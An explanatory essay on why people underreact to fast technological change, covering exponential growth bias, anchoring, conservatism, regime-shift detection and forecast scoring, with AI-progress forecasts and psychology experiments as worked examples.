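# Why people underreact to fast technological change, and whether some forecasters see it earlier

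## What underreaction means and how forecasts are scored

Underreaction means changing one's beliefs, forecasts or actions less than the evidence available at the time warrants. Psychologists and economists study it in laboratories and financial markets. Forecasting researchers look for it in predictions about new technologies, where a quantity may double several times before most people revise their view of it.

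Artificial intelligence provides recent examples. Superforecasters are people researchers identified as the most accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitical questions. They expected OpenAI and Anthropic to be earning a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports that the two companies had reached $100 billion by July. It reviews eighteen months of such forecasts, including Todd's own. In May, AI passed the general public's median forecast for the longest software task it would reliably complete by December. The survey that collected that forecast, for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026), was still open at the time.

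People draw two claims from cases like these. The first is that people in general react too slowly to fast-growing technologies because they read a curve as a straight line, stay close to their initial number, favour the status quo, or fail to picture what could replace it. The second is that a small group of people sees such change earlier than everyone else. Both claims have serious alternative explanations. Slow reaction may be correct, since steep trends do flatten, and a person who called one revolution in advance may have been lucky or may predict revolutions often.

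### Beliefs, forecasts and actions

"Underreaction" can mean that a person's beliefs move too little in response to a given piece of evidence, that their forecasts are repeatedly too low, or that they hold a sound belief but do not act on it. A person can have one of these failings without the others.

Suppose Amira is one of three partners in a translation agency at a time when machine translation is improving quickly. She thinks there is a 20% chance that software will do most of the agency's routine work within three years. She then watches a trial that ought to raise her estimate to 43%, but she raises it only to 25%. Psychologists call this error of changing a belief too little conservatism. If the software happens to stall, her low forecast will look wise, and nobody who checks only results will notice the mistake. Retraining staff is cheap, so she might still sensibly start on it at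 25%.

Bruno revises his view exactly as far as his evidence warrants, and he plans the agency's hiring to match. But he relies on published tests of software that is a year old by the time the tests appear. Each spring he forecasts the share of the work that software will do by winter, and each winter the true share is higher. His forecasts are too low even though he reasons correctly from the evidence he has. But a run of misses in one direction is itself evidence, so after three or four of them Bruno should add a correction, and if he doesn't, he is making the same mistake as Amira.

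Chen correctly puts the chance at 80% and says so at every meeting, but still signs a ten-year lease on a larger office for human translators. Chen's actions lag behind the belief. Outsiders should be slow to conclude this, because the lease may have been a bargain or easy to sublet, and acting early has downsides of its own.

Published forecasts mostly concern Bruno's kind of problem. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* cites the institute's earlier finding that experts and superforecasters had both underestimated AI progress on three benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks used to score AI systems. Three misses in the same direction suggest that the forecasts shared a fault, but they don't show what it was.

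Todd's account of the forecasts in that review shows why. In early 2025 it was unclear whether AI progress, which had sped up in 2024, would stay on the faster trend or return to the older one. Todd often forecast a figure halfway between the two. He now counts this as a mistake, but it isn't clearly one, because someone who finds both trends about equally likely has good reason to choose a figure between them, even though it will be too low if the faster trend continues. Todd also admits giving too little weight to the possibility of a further speed-up, which is closer to an error of judgement.

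### How far a belief should move

To say that Amira moved "too little" is to assume a standard. The usual one is Bayes' rule, the formula in probability theory for revising a belief in the light of new evidence. For a hypothesis H and a piece of evidence E, it runs:

P(H given E) = P(E given H) × P(H) ÷ [P(E given H) × P(H) + P(E given not-H) × P(not-H)]

Amira's hypothesis is that the software is on course to take over the routine work, and her evidence is its very good score in the trial. Suppose software that is on course would score that well 60% of the time, and software that is not would do so 20% of the time. Suppose also that the software is on course at 20 of every 100 agencies in her position. Then 12 of those 20 would see the good score, and so would 16 of the other 80. The software is therefore on course at 12 of the 28 agencies with a good score, or 43%.

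The same calculation is quicker with odds. Amira starts at 1 to 4. The good score is three times as likely if her hypothesis is true as if it is false, so she multiplies by three and gets 3 to 4. An equally strong result from a second, independent trial would raise her odds to 9 to 4, a probability of 69%.

How much Amira should change her estimate depends on that multiplier. If a good score were equally likely either way, the multiplier would be one and she should leave her estimate unchanged, however impressive the trial felt. People who disagree about whether the public is underreacting to a new result often agree about the result but not about the multiplier.

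Noise in a measurement pulls the multiplier towards one. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), an essay by Ajeya Cotra in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, gives an example. Cotra works at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. METR had estimated that the model Claude Opus 4.6 could complete, about half the time, software tasks that take a skilled person 12 hours, with a margin of error from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra did not take the 12-hour estimate literally and gave more weight to a simpler count: the model had solved, at least some of the time, 14 of the 19 test tasks that take people longer than eight hours.

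A small revision therefore does not by itself show underreaction. The Forecasting Research Institute asked the same people twice, nine months apart, how much AI will matter by 2040. They answered on a scale where 7 stands for a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and 8 for a technology of the century, such as electricity. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About three-quarters of the participants stayed within one level of their earlier answer. Even though AI exceeded one forecast after another in those nine months, these revisions were too small only if the results were much more likely in a world heading for level 9 than in one heading for level 8. A strong year for AI might be common in both.

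### Exponential growth, doubling time and the S-curve

A quantity grows exponentially when it grows by a constant factor in each equal period. The time it takes to double is therefore constant, and is called its doubling time. In *Intuition and exponential growth*, Schonger and Sele (2021) asked students in Switzerland how many people in a country would have caught a disease after 30 days if 974 had caught it so far and the number doubled every three days. The middle column below follows the number through its ten doublings. The right-hand column adds a limit of 100,000 people who can catch the disease, which was not part of the students' problem.

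| Day | Doubling every three days | Same start, ceiling of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 974 | 974 |
| 3 | 1,948 | 1,900 |
| 6 | 3,896 | 3,800 |
| 9 | 7,792 | 7,300 |
| 12 | 15,584 | 13,600 |
| 15 | 31,168 | 23,900 |
| 18 | 62,336 | 38,600 |
| 21 | 124,672 | 55,700 |
| 24 | 249,344 | 71,600 |
| 27 | 498,688 | 83,400 |
| 30 | 997,376 | 91,000 |

On an ordinary, or linear, chart ten centimetres high, the line for the middle column climbs only about three millimetres by day 15, halfway through, and most people would call it flat. The last three days alone add five centimetres, although the number has doubled every three days throughout. The line steepens because a linear scale gives equal distances to equal additions, and later doublings add far more people than earlier ones.

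A logarithmic scale gives equal distances to equal multiplications, so each doubling takes up the same space and steady exponential growth forms a straight line. Todd admits to having missed what this means for AI benchmarks. On a steady exponential, a rise from 2% to 4% is the same size step as a rise from 10% to 20%, and someone who expects 12% to follow 10% is thinking linearly. Todd forecast that AI systems would score 32% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, at the end of 2026. They scored 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

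The speed of growth can be stated as a rate or as a doubling time; growth of 26% a day is the same as doubling every three days. Halving the doubling time squares the growth over a given period. If the disease doubled every six days, it would spread 32-fold in a month, but at one doubling every three days it spreads 1,024-fold. METR's time horizon, which measures the length of task an AI system can complete, shows the same effect. According to *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a February 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, it was growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. That is equivalent to its doubling time falling from about seven and a half months to a little over three and a half.

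Real quantities run into limits. The right-hand column is an S-curve, which looks exponential at first, then slows and levels off at a ceiling. The disease spreads more slowly as it runs out of people to infect, and the daily increase peaks when half of the people it can infect have caught it. Benchmark scores must also level off, because no system can score above 100%. On day 9 the two columns differ by about 6%, less than the expected error in counting cases during an epidemic, but on day 30 they differ by a factor of eleven. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns against fitting an S-curve to early data alone, because small differences in the data produce very different ceilings.

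### Scoring a forecast

Probability forecasts are seldom simply right or wrong, so researchers grade them with a score, most commonly the Brier score. This is the average, over all questions, of the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and zero is perfect. Someone who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25.

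Suppose Dana and Emil each forecast whether three events will happen by the end of a year, and all three do.

| Question | Dana's probability | Dana's squared gap | Emil's probability | Emil's squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 0.0025 | 70% | 0.09 |
| 2 | 90% | 0.01 | 60% | 0.16 |
| 3 | 5% | 0.9025 | 40% | 0.36 |
| Average (Brier score) | | 0.305 | | 0.203 |

Dana was nearly perfect on two questions and still did worse than a person who answered 50% each time, because squaring the errors penalizes a confident mistake heavily. If the third event had not happened, Dana would have scored 0.005 and Emil 0.137. With so few questions, one event determines which forecaster seems better.

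The Brier score combines two abilities, calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match actual frequencies, so that events given a 70% probability happen 70% of the time. Discrimination is giving higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't. If 30% of the events in a set happen, a forecaster who answers 30% every time has perfect calibration but no discrimination, and scores 0.21. A second forecaster, who answers 60% for every event that happens and 40% for every event that doesn't, has perfect discrimination but poor calibration, and gets a lower, and therefore better, score of 0.16. People who underreact to technological change may well resemble the second forecaster, in that they know quite accurately the order in which advances will come but expect all of them too late.

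Calibration also explains why one wrong forecast doesn't show underreaction. Events that a good forecaster gives a 10% chance should happen one time in ten. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), one round of the Forecasting Research Institute's regular panel, reports that experts gave a 10% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2027. These are famous open questions in mathematics, each with a million-dollar prize. Todd gave 7%. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to one of them, which its AI had found, and Todd calls that 7% "woefully off". He may be right, but a single event can't show it, because events with a 7% chance do happen.

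The same goes for a median forecast, which the forecaster thinks is as likely to be too low as too high. Good medians turn out too low half the time, so the $90 billion forecast for AI revenue proves little by itself.

Repeated surprises are stronger evidence of poor calibration than a single one. Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance to each of ten unrelated events. If the forecaster is well calibrated, three or more of them will happen about 7% of the time, and four or more only about 1% of the time, so four would be strong evidence of poor calibration. This calculation assumes the events are unrelated, but benchmark scores, company revenue and mathematical discoveries all rise together when AI improves faster than expected. One unexpectedly fast year can therefore make ten forecasts wrong at once, and those ten misses may be little more evidence than one.

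## Exponential growth bias: judging a curve as a straight line

Exponential growth bias is the tendency to judge exponential growth as if it were nearly linear, and so to underestimate it. Researchers have studied it in laboratory experiments since the 1970s. When forecasts about a real technology are repeatedly too low, we can't tell why from the forecasts alone. Experiments can help narrow down the cause because the researchers choose the growth process and so know the right answer.

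### The pollution experiment

In 1975, the psychologists Wagenaar and Sagaria published what seems to have been the first experiment on this bias. They showed people an air pollution index for five consecutive years (3, 7, 20, 55 and 148) and asked some of them to predict, by intuition, what it would be five years later. Each figure is about 2.7 times the one before, and continuing at that rate gives about 22,000. Repeating the last year's increase of 93 gives 613. *Exponential Growth Bias and the Law* (Teichman and Zamir, 2022) reports that 90% of the participants gave less than half the correct figure, and two-thirds gave less than a tenth of it.

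Wagenaar and Sagaria thought that people do multiply, but by far too little. In the version of their model given by Wagenaar and Timmers (1978) in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points*, people typically used an exponent less than a fifth of the true one. Someone who used exactly a fifth would multiply the pollution index by about 1.2 a year instead of 2.7, and would predict roughly 400. Jones (1984), in *Perception of inflation*, used later results to argue that people instead see a polynomial, a curve such as a square or a cube, which steepens over time but never compounds. "Judging a curve as a straight line" is therefore shorthand, since the early researchers agreed that people's mental curve was much too flat but disagreed about its form.

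The 1975 experiment became the standard citation, but its reputation has since suffered. Hamann (2022), in *On getting it right by being wrong*, calls it "seriously flawed" and urges researchers to read what they cite, so that they catch such errors quickly instead of repeating them for decades. One weakness is clear from the task itself, since participants had to infer the rule from five numbers and had no assurance that it would continue to hold. Someone who doubted that air pollution could rise 150-fold in five years had a sensible reason to answer low, but the experiment would have counted them as biased.

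Later studies that did not use the pollution index also found that people underestimate exponential growth. In *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs* (2022), Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene asked 521 people to extend trends in scatterplots. Participants extended linear trends precisely and almost without bias but frequently underestimated exponential ones, so a general inability to read charts can't explain the error. Other researchers told participants the growth rate so that they didn't have to estimate it. The size of the error, however, varies greatly with how researchers ask the question.

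### A model with one number

Levy and Tasoff (2016), in *Exponential-Growth Bias and Lifecycle Consumption*, describe the bias with a single number, a, for how accurately a person perceives compounding. For one unit that grows at a rate i in each period, the perceived value is:

(1 + a × i) × (1 + a × i) × … + (1 − a) × i + (1 − a) × i + …

with one multiplied bracket and one added term for every period. When a = 1 the added terms vanish and the formula is ordinary compound growth. When a = 0 the brackets all equal one, and what remains is a straight line. Levy and Tasoff offer a picture for the cases in between: it is as if part of each period's interest went into an account that compounds, and the rest went under the mattress.

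For a quantity that doubles in every period, i = 1. If it starts at 1, someone with a = 0.5 estimates its size after ten periods as 1.5^10, or 57.7, plus 10 × 0.5, for a total of about 63. The correct answer is 1,024.

| Accuracy (a) | Perceived size after 1 doubling | After 5 doublings | After 10 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (straight line) | 2 | 6 | 11 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 6.8 | 17 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 10 | 63 |
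| 0.75 | 2 | 18 | 272 |
| 0.9 | 2 | 25 | 614 |
| 1 (correct) | 2 | 32 | 1,024 |

Everyone in the table is right after one period, because nothing has compounded yet, but the gaps between their estimates widen with each further doubling. The same error also makes people expect the quantity to reach a given level later than it does. A person with a = 0.5 expects it to reach about 1,000 after 17 periods, but it takes only 10.

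Levy and Tasoff measured exponential growth bias in 569 people from a nationally representative American panel. Their measure, a, is 0 for someone who treats growth as a straight line and 1 for someone who compounds correctly. A typical question described a $100 asset that grows by 10% in each of 20 periods and asked what fixed sum would equal its final value. The correct answer is $673, while a straight line gives $300. Participants earned up to 80 cents a question for accuracy, had a week to finish, and could use any tool they liked. Even so, the median a was 0.53. A third of the participants had an a of exactly 0, and only 4% were fully correct. Under the model, a person with an a of 0.53 would perceive ten doublings, a 1,024-fold rise, as a 75-fold rise.

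Two of their results suggest that these people were thinking along a straight line. First, when the question covered a single period, three-quarters of people gave the exact answer, whereas Wagenaar and Sagaria's model implies an error from the first period on. Second, when the question was about an asset that shrinks, twice as many people guessed too low as too high. Straight-line thinking leads to guesses that are too low because an asset that loses 10% in each of five periods keeps 59% of its value, but a person who subtracts 10 points each time expects 50%. Cautious guesses that stayed close to the starting figure would have been too high.

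The same degree of bias causes much larger errors when predicting a technology that doubles every few months than when predicting the growth of a savings account. At 5% growth per period over 20 periods, someone with a = 0 underestimates the final value by about a quarter, and someone with a = 0.9 by about 5%. Over ten doublings, the first person's estimate is 99% too low and the second's is 40% too low.

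Some evidence from household finance suggests that the bias matters outside experiments. In *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance* (2009), Stango and Zinman used answers to an interest-rate question in American surveys from 1977 and 1983. As Levy and Tasoff recount, people who made larger errors on the question had more short-term debt relative to their income, saved less and held less of their wealth in shares. In a second paper, Stango and Zinman found that the gap between the rates paid by the most and least biased borrowers narrowed when the government enforced a law requiring lenders to disclose annual interest rates. This suggests that lenders had been charging more to people who misjudged the cost of borrowing.

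Levy and Tasoff found that, with income, age and education held equal, people who fully accounted for compounding (a = 1) had 55% to 90% more savings than people who saw growth as a straight line (a = 0). They warn that the link may not be causal, since managing money could itself teach people about compound interest.

### Estimates during the pandemic

The COVID-19 pandemic let researchers study this bias using exponential growth that participants cared about. In March 2020, for *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (2020), Lammers, Crusius and Gast asked Americans to guess the total number of cases in their country on each of the previous five days. On average, participants underestimated the growth over those days by 45.7%. Their guesses were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two. Conservatives underestimated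 the growth more than liberals did, which Lammers and colleagues connect to President Trump's early remarks playing down the virus.

This first study measures knowledge of the news as well as understanding of growth. A participant who knew the count only vaguely and guessed a middling number for every day would also produce a line that was too flat, even if they understood compounding.

The third study is cleaner in this respect, because everyone was told the current number of cases and that it was doubling every three days. One group directly estimated the number 15 days ahead. The other group first estimated four intermediate points, each three days, or one doubling, apart. Working in steps raised the final estimates by 173%, to about 2.7 times those of the first group.

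The stepwise group also supported social distancing and a lockdown more, and in a statistical analysis their higher estimates accounted for this. In the second study, Lammers and colleagues warned half the participants that many people wrongly imagine steady growth, and told them that cases were doubling every three days. Those participants drew a more curved line and supported distancing more than the others did. Both effects on opinion were statistically significant, though not by a wide margin (p = 0.024 and p = 0.019). In the second study, some of the added support may have come from fear at how fast cases were doubling, rather than from a better understanding of growth.

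Teichman and Zamir attribute governments' slow response to COVID-19 to exponential growth bias. The bias plausibly contributed, but its effect is hard to separate from other causes. A minister who understood the curve perfectly might still have waited, because closing schools is disruptive and unpopular. The experiments show that people who perceive faster growth favour stronger measures, but they don't show why cabinets delayed.

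### Wording and charts that shrink the error

In their problem of the 974 infected people, Schonger and Sele told half of the Swiss students that cases doubled every three days, and the other half that cases grew by 26% a day. They asked everyone to answer without a calculator. *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases* (Schonger and Sele, 2020), a fuller account of the experiment, describes two further groups, who had to say how long the disease would take to reach a million cases.

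| Question and correct answer | Students told "26% a day" | Students told "doubles every three days" |
|---|---|---|
| How many cases after 30 days? (about 1 million) | Median 15,000; 90% too low | Median 256,000; 67% too low |
| How long until 1 million cases? (30 days) | Median 30 days; 42% too long | Median 30 days; 21% too long |

Stating the growth as a doubling time instead of a growth rate raised the median answer 17-fold. No single value of a in Levy and Tasoff's model fits both groups, since the median answer implies an a of about 0.3 for the students who saw a growth rate and about 0.74 for those who saw a doubling time. So a person's bias depends partly on how the problem is presented. People can work from a doubling time by counting (two thousand, four thousand, eight thousand), but few can raise 1.26 to the thirtieth power in their heads. The doubling-time group's median answer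 of 256,000 equals 1,000 doubled eight times instead of the correct ten.

Asking students when the disease would reach a million helped even more, because it spared them the step they find hardest, imagining how large the result will be. Students did well even when they couldn't get the answer by luckily guessing a round "one month". When the disease doubled every eight days, the correct wait was 80 days, and the median student in the doubling-time group answered 80. Still, a fifth to a half of the students, depending on the version, gave too late a date.

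The scale of a chart also matters, because exponential growth forms a straight line on a logarithmic chart, which people can extend. In *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, Hutzler, Richlan and colleagues (2021) showed 122 volunteers the first 20 days of an imaginary epidemic and asked for the number of cases on day 30. When cases grew by about 31% a day on average, estimates from logarithmic charts came close to the correct figure, while estimates from linear charts fell further short. At the fastest growth rates, logarithmic charts mostly lost their advantage, except over linear charts whose axis ran up to 10,000, as it might to include a country further into its epidemic. That axis flattened the early curve against the bottom of the chart, as happens when a young technology is plotted beside a mature one on a linear scale.

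Logarithmic charts cause errors too. In *Is my visualization better than yours?*, Melnik-Leroy, Aidokas and colleagues (2023) gave 95 Lithuanian students either a linear or a logarithmic chart of invented case numbers for three countries. When asked whether Czech cases were more likely to grow like Spain's or like Finland's, 96% of students with the logarithmic chart answered correctly, compared with 60% of those with the linear one. But only 42% could correctly read a single day's figure from the logarithmic chart, compared with 86% for the linear chart. Many read a point halfway between the marks for 100 and 1,000 as 500, when it meant about 300. When asked to predict a specific number, students with the linear chart guessed too low and those with the logarithmic chart guessed too high, so forecasters who rely on logarithmic charts may overestimate growth instead of underestimating it.

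A third remedy is to show the inverse of the quantity. Timmers and Wagenaar (1977), in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, found that people judge falling series far better than rising ones, whether they see numbers or graphs. If the number of computations per dollar doubles every year, the price per computation halves every year. On this evidence, people should find the falling price easier to follow.

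### Who reads growth well, and who thinks they do

Levy and Tasoff's participants ranged from people who ignored compounding to a few who fully accounted for it. Part of this spread is a stable difference between people. In the control group, 126 people's first ten answers gave a = 0 (no compounding), and 78 of them (62%) scored zero again on a second set of questions, far more than chance would produce. But more than a third changed category even though the questions were similar, so one short test would be a poor way to identify people who judge growth well.

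Timmers and Wagenaar found considerable differences between individuals, and about a quarter of their participants met the correct standard on the numerical versions of the task. They concluded that falling series distinguish able participants from the rest better than rising series, which are so hard that nearly everyone fails.

General education does not seem to explain why some people show more of the bias than others. In the American panel, a had no correlation with education, age, race or sex. The bias was also widespread among the Swiss students, who attended leading universities and in many cases studied law or medicine. Evidence on mathematical training is mixed. Melnik-Leroy and colleagues compared students of foreign languages with students of computer science and found no significant difference at first. After a short lesson on exponential growth and chart scales, both groups improved,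 the computer scientists more so. Melnik-Leroy and colleagues also report that Ciccione and colleagues found smaller errors among people who knew more mathematics, while Wagenaar and Sagaria found no benefit from it. Mathematics may give people the means to correct the error without prompting them to use it.

Levy and Tasoff's results on tools fit this reading. The 6% of participants who reported using an online calculator had a median a of 0.96, against 0.56 for those who did not. The calculator may have helped them, or people who already understood compounding may have been more likely to look for one. Either way, most participants did not look for one, even though they had a week, an internet connection and a small payment for accuracy. Showing some participants a graph of how $100 grows had no measurable effect.

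Most people who have the bias do not know it. Lammers and colleagues summarize earlier research in which the people who knew least about exponential growth, and applied linear thinking most consistently, were especially confident in their wrong forecasts. They were confident because extending a straight line is a clear method that gives a clear answer, with no sign of error. Goda, Levy and colleagues, in *The Role of Time Preferences and Exponential-Growth Bias in Retirement Savings*, found that people who were unaware of their biases had lower retirement savings, even after accounting for the effect of the biases themselves. People who know they have the bias can ask for help or do the calculation.

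People can know about the bias in general and still show it. At the end of their experiment, Schonger and Sele asked the students how the others had probably done. Of those who had seen growth rates, 83% said that most participants had answered too low, as did 91% of those who had seen doubling times. In the same two groups, 90% and 67% had answered too low themselves, so at least some students made the error they attributed to others.

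This is the first evidence for the claim that some people see fast change earlier than others, but it supports only a modest version of that claim. A minority read a given growth rate more accurately than most people, and do so fairly consistently. However, a score of a = 1 shows a grasp of compound interest, and these experiments didn't require anyone to notice a new trend or decide whether to believe in it.

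### When the rate is unknown

Most of these experiments state the growth rate or show a clean curve, and in several, participants are asked not to calculate. A technology forecaster, by contrast, can compound growth without error in a spreadsheet, but has to estimate the rate from a few noisy measurements and can't be sure it will last. Teichman and Zamir note that real growth often slows into an S-curve or passes through several phases.

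The laboratory evidence therefore applies most directly to people who don't calculate the growth, such as a newspaper reader or a manager who glances at a chart and imagines next year as this year plus a bit. The behaviour of Levy and Tasoff's participants suggests that most people don't calculate, even when doing so would benefit them. The evidence applies less to professional forecasters who fit curves, and their low forecasts may have other causes.

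Suppose a measure of AI ability has been doubling every three and a half months, and a forecaster predicts that it will grow 63-fold over the next three years. If the trend holds, the measure will double about ten times and grow about 1,000-fold. The forecaster may expect the trend to hold but misjudge the curve, with a = 0.5. Or the forecaster may have no bias and judge that progress will slow to one doubling every six months, which gives 64-fold growth. Asking the forecaster for an expected doubling time as well would distinguish the two explanations, because the answer would be three and a half months in the first case and six months in the second.

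## Anchoring, conservatism and noticing that the trend has changed

A forecaster who compounds growth correctly still has to choose a starting number and decide how much to revise the forecast when new measurements arrive. Psychologists have found systematic errors at both steps. They have also studied the harder task of noticing that the trend itself has changed.

### The starting number and the size of the revision

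Anchoring means staying too close to a starting number when making an estimate. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman gave the best-known demonstration in 1974. They spun a wheel of fortune rigged to stop at either 10 or 65, asked people whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and then asked them to estimate the percentage. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw 10 and 45% among people who saw 65, although the wheel obviously carried no information about the United Nations.

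In another experiment, closer to the problem of growth, they gave students five seconds to estimate a product. Students who saw 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5 × 6 × 7 × 8 gave a median answer of 512, while students who saw the same numbers in descending order gave a median of 2,250. The correct answer is 40,320. People have time for only the first few multiplications, and they then raise that partial result by too little.

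In the 1960s, the psychologist Ward Edwards used bags of poker chips to study conservatism, the tendency to revise a probability by less than Bayes' rule requires. Suppose one bag holds 700 red and 300 blue chips, and another holds 300 red and 700 blue. Someone picks a bag at random and draws 12 chips, returning each one before drawing the next. Eight are red and four are blue. Most people estimate a 70% to 80% chance that the chips came from the mostly red bag, but the correct answer is 97%.

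Each red chip is 7/3 times as likely to come from the mostly red bag as from the other, and each blue chip is equally strong evidence in the opposite direction. The four blue chips cancel four of the red ones, and the remaining four red chips multiply the odds by (7/3)^4, or about 30. A person who answers 70% has odds of 7 to 3, which a single red chip would justify. Edwards estimated that it took two to five observations to change people's minds as much as one observation should.

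Anchoring means being pulled toward an arbitrary starting number, while conservatism means revising an estimate too little when evidence arrives. Amira, the translator who raised her estimate from 20% to 25% when the evidence called for 43%, was conservative. Her 20% may have been sensible, but she multiplied her odds by 1.33 instead of 3. She would have been anchoring if she had taken the 20% from a salesman's casual remark and a remark about 60% would have left her with a much higher estimate. Researchers test for anchoring by varying the starting number and keeping the evidence the same, and for conservatism by keeping the starting number the same and checking whether people revise as much as the evidence warrants.

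The errors can reinforce each other, because a person who revises a forecast every few months starts each time from the previous one. An outdated starting figure also causes a larger error when growth is fast. If a quantity quadruples every year, a six-month-old figure is half the current one, and a forecaster who starts from it will predict half the correct value even with the right growth rate. Some forecasters of AI companies' revenue started from outdated figures.

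### Two urns and a hidden switch

In Edwards's experiments the chips came from the same bag throughout. A technology forecaster can't assume that the process generating the data will stay the same, as the speed-up in AI progress in 2024 showed. Researchers call a change in that process a regime shift.

In *Detecting Regime Shifts*, Massey and Wu (2005) turned this problem into a game with two urns. The red urn holds mostly red balls, and the blue urn holds blue balls in the same proportion. A computer starts with the red urn. Before each of ten draws, it switches permanently to the blue urn with probability q. After each draw, participants state the probability that the computer has switched.

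The strength of the signals, d, is the chance of drawing a red ball from the red urn divided by the chance of drawing one from the blue urn. If the urns are split 60 to 40, d is 1.5, and a blue ball is only weak evidence of a switch. If they are split 90 to 10, d is 9, and a blue ball is strong evidence. Participants see the make-up of the urns and the value of q on the screen throughout, so they have the information to calculate the right answer.

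The calculation is easiest in odds, meaning the probability that the computer has switched divided by the probability that it hasn't. After each ball:

- new odds = (old odds + q) ÷ (1 − q) × d, if the ball is blue
- new odds = (old odds + q) ÷ (1 − q) ÷ d, if the ball is red

Adding q and dividing by 1 − q allows for the chance that the computer switched just before this draw. Multiplying or dividing by d then accounts for the ball's colour. The old odds start at zero because the computer always begins with the red urn.

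In a changeable system with clear signals (q = 0.1, d = 9), the chance of a switch is 10% before the first ball appears. If the ball is blue, the odds become 0.1 ÷ 0.9 × 9 = 1, or a 50% chance. In a stable system with noisy signals (q = 0.01, d = 1.5), the chance starts at 1%, and a blue ball raises the odds to 0.01 ÷ 0.99 × 1.5 ≈ 0.015, or a chance of about 1.5%. The table continues both cases for an unbroken run of blue balls.

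| Blue balls in a row | Changeable system, clear signals (q = 0.1, d = 9) | Stable system, noisy signals (q = 0.01, d = 1.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1.5% |
| 2 | 92% | 3.7% |
| 3 | 99% | 6.8% |
| 5 | over 99.9% | 17% |
| 9 | over 99.9% | 55% |

After one blue ball, the probability that a switch has happened is 50% in the changeable system and less than 2% in the stable one, where it takes nine blue balls in a row to reach 50%. Someone who answers 20% in both cases is 30 points too low in the changeable system and more than 18 points too high in the stable one.

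Massey and Wu call this error system neglect. People react to the signal and give too little weight to how reliable it is and how often change occurs. The idea comes from work by Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky on coins. Suppose a coin is biased to land on one side 70% of the time, and you don't know which side. The strength of the evidence for heads depends only on how many more heads than tails you see. The difference is four if you get 32 heads in 60 flips, and three if you get four heads in five. The 60 flips are therefore stronger evidence of a bias towards heads, even though four out of five looks more convincing.

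### What people did

In the first experiment, 40 people at the University of Chicago each played 18 rounds for money in systems with q between 0.02 and 0.20 and d between 1.5 and 9. They were generally conservative, underreacting in 11 of the 12 systems. After a blue ball they typically raised their estimate by 8 points when they should have raised it by 16.

Participants' answers also varied far too little from one system to another. Massey and Wu fitted a version of the formula to the answers and found that participants behaved as if a 2% chance of a switch were about 3%, and a 20% chance only 10%. They treated a ball with a strength of 1.5 as if its strength were about 2, and one with a strength of 9 as if it were about 5.5. Their answers were furthest from the correct ones where change was most frequent and the signals clearest.

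Part of this underreaction could be an artefact, because when the correct answer is near 100%, random errors mostly fall below it. Massey and Wu therefore ran another experiment, using sequences that led to the same correct answer in different systems. In a fairly stable, noisy system (q = 0.05, d = 1.5), three red balls followed by three blue ones imply a 41% chance of a switch. The sequence red, red, blue, red, blue, red implies the same chance in a more changeable, clearer system (q = 0.15, d = 4). Participants tended to give higher estimates when the balls looked like a change than when the system made one likely, and 29 of the 32 did so in most comparisons.

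In the last experiment, 50 students predicted the colour of the next ball. An ideal player starts predicting blue once the chance of a switch passes 50%, whatever the system. On average, the students waited until that chance was 90% in the most changeable system with the clearest signals, but started predicting blue at only 11% in the most stable system with the noisiest signals.

These students overreacted in nearly the same game, changing their predictions 42% more often overall than an ideal player would. Massey and Wu suspect that anchoring explains some of the difference. People who state a probability can raise their previous answer slightly, but people who must choose red or blue can only keep their answer or switch. The same public might therefore seem to underreact in a survey that asks for probabilities and overreact in a market where people have to buy or sell.

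### A rival explanation, and whether practice helps

In *Regime shift detection and neurocomputational substrates for under and overreactions to change*, Wang, Wu and Wu repeated the game with 30 people in a brain scanner and ran control tasks with two other groups of 30. They found the same pattern. Participants treated a 1% chance of a switch as nearly 4%, and a 10% chance as less than 7%. Sensitivity to the clarity of the signals correlated with activity in a network at the front and top of the brain, while sensitivity to the chance of a switch correlated with activity in a region behind the forehead. This suggests that the brain handles the two quantities separately, but it doesn't explain why people give them too little weight.

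A reviewer for the journal eLife objected that many other explanations fit the data. Participants might be pulling each value towards the average of those they had seen in the experiment. The average chance of a switch was about 5%, so a person who leaned towards it would raise 1% and lower 10%, as people did. The reviewer added that participants might be ignoring the numbers altogether, or might be reluctant to report probabilities far from 50%. Wang and colleagues replied by pointing to Massey and Wu's matched sequences. Those sequences count against a general reluctance to give extreme answers, but they don't rule out a pull on q and d themselves, since someone who treats every q as 5% would make the same errors on matched sequences.

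Li, Massey and Wu (2025) designed the experiment in *Learning to detect change* to study practice, but it also bears on this dispute. Each of 240 students played 20 rounds with a single system, so q and d never changed. The students still neglected the system, with 43 of 48 comparisons between systems going the expected way, even though they had no range of values to average. The pattern was somewhat weaker than in the 2005 experiment, so a pull towards the average may explain part of the original result but can't explain all of it. The students could also have arrived with a general sense of how often things change.

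Practice helped little, even though the students found out after each round when the computer had switched. Over the 20 rounds, 131 of the 240 improved relative to perfect play, which is about what chance would produce. The students who did learn were mostly in systems with the clearest signals, and system neglect was still present in the last four rounds. The students earned $11.05 on average, compared with $12.95 for perfect reasoning and $8.00 for always answering 50%.

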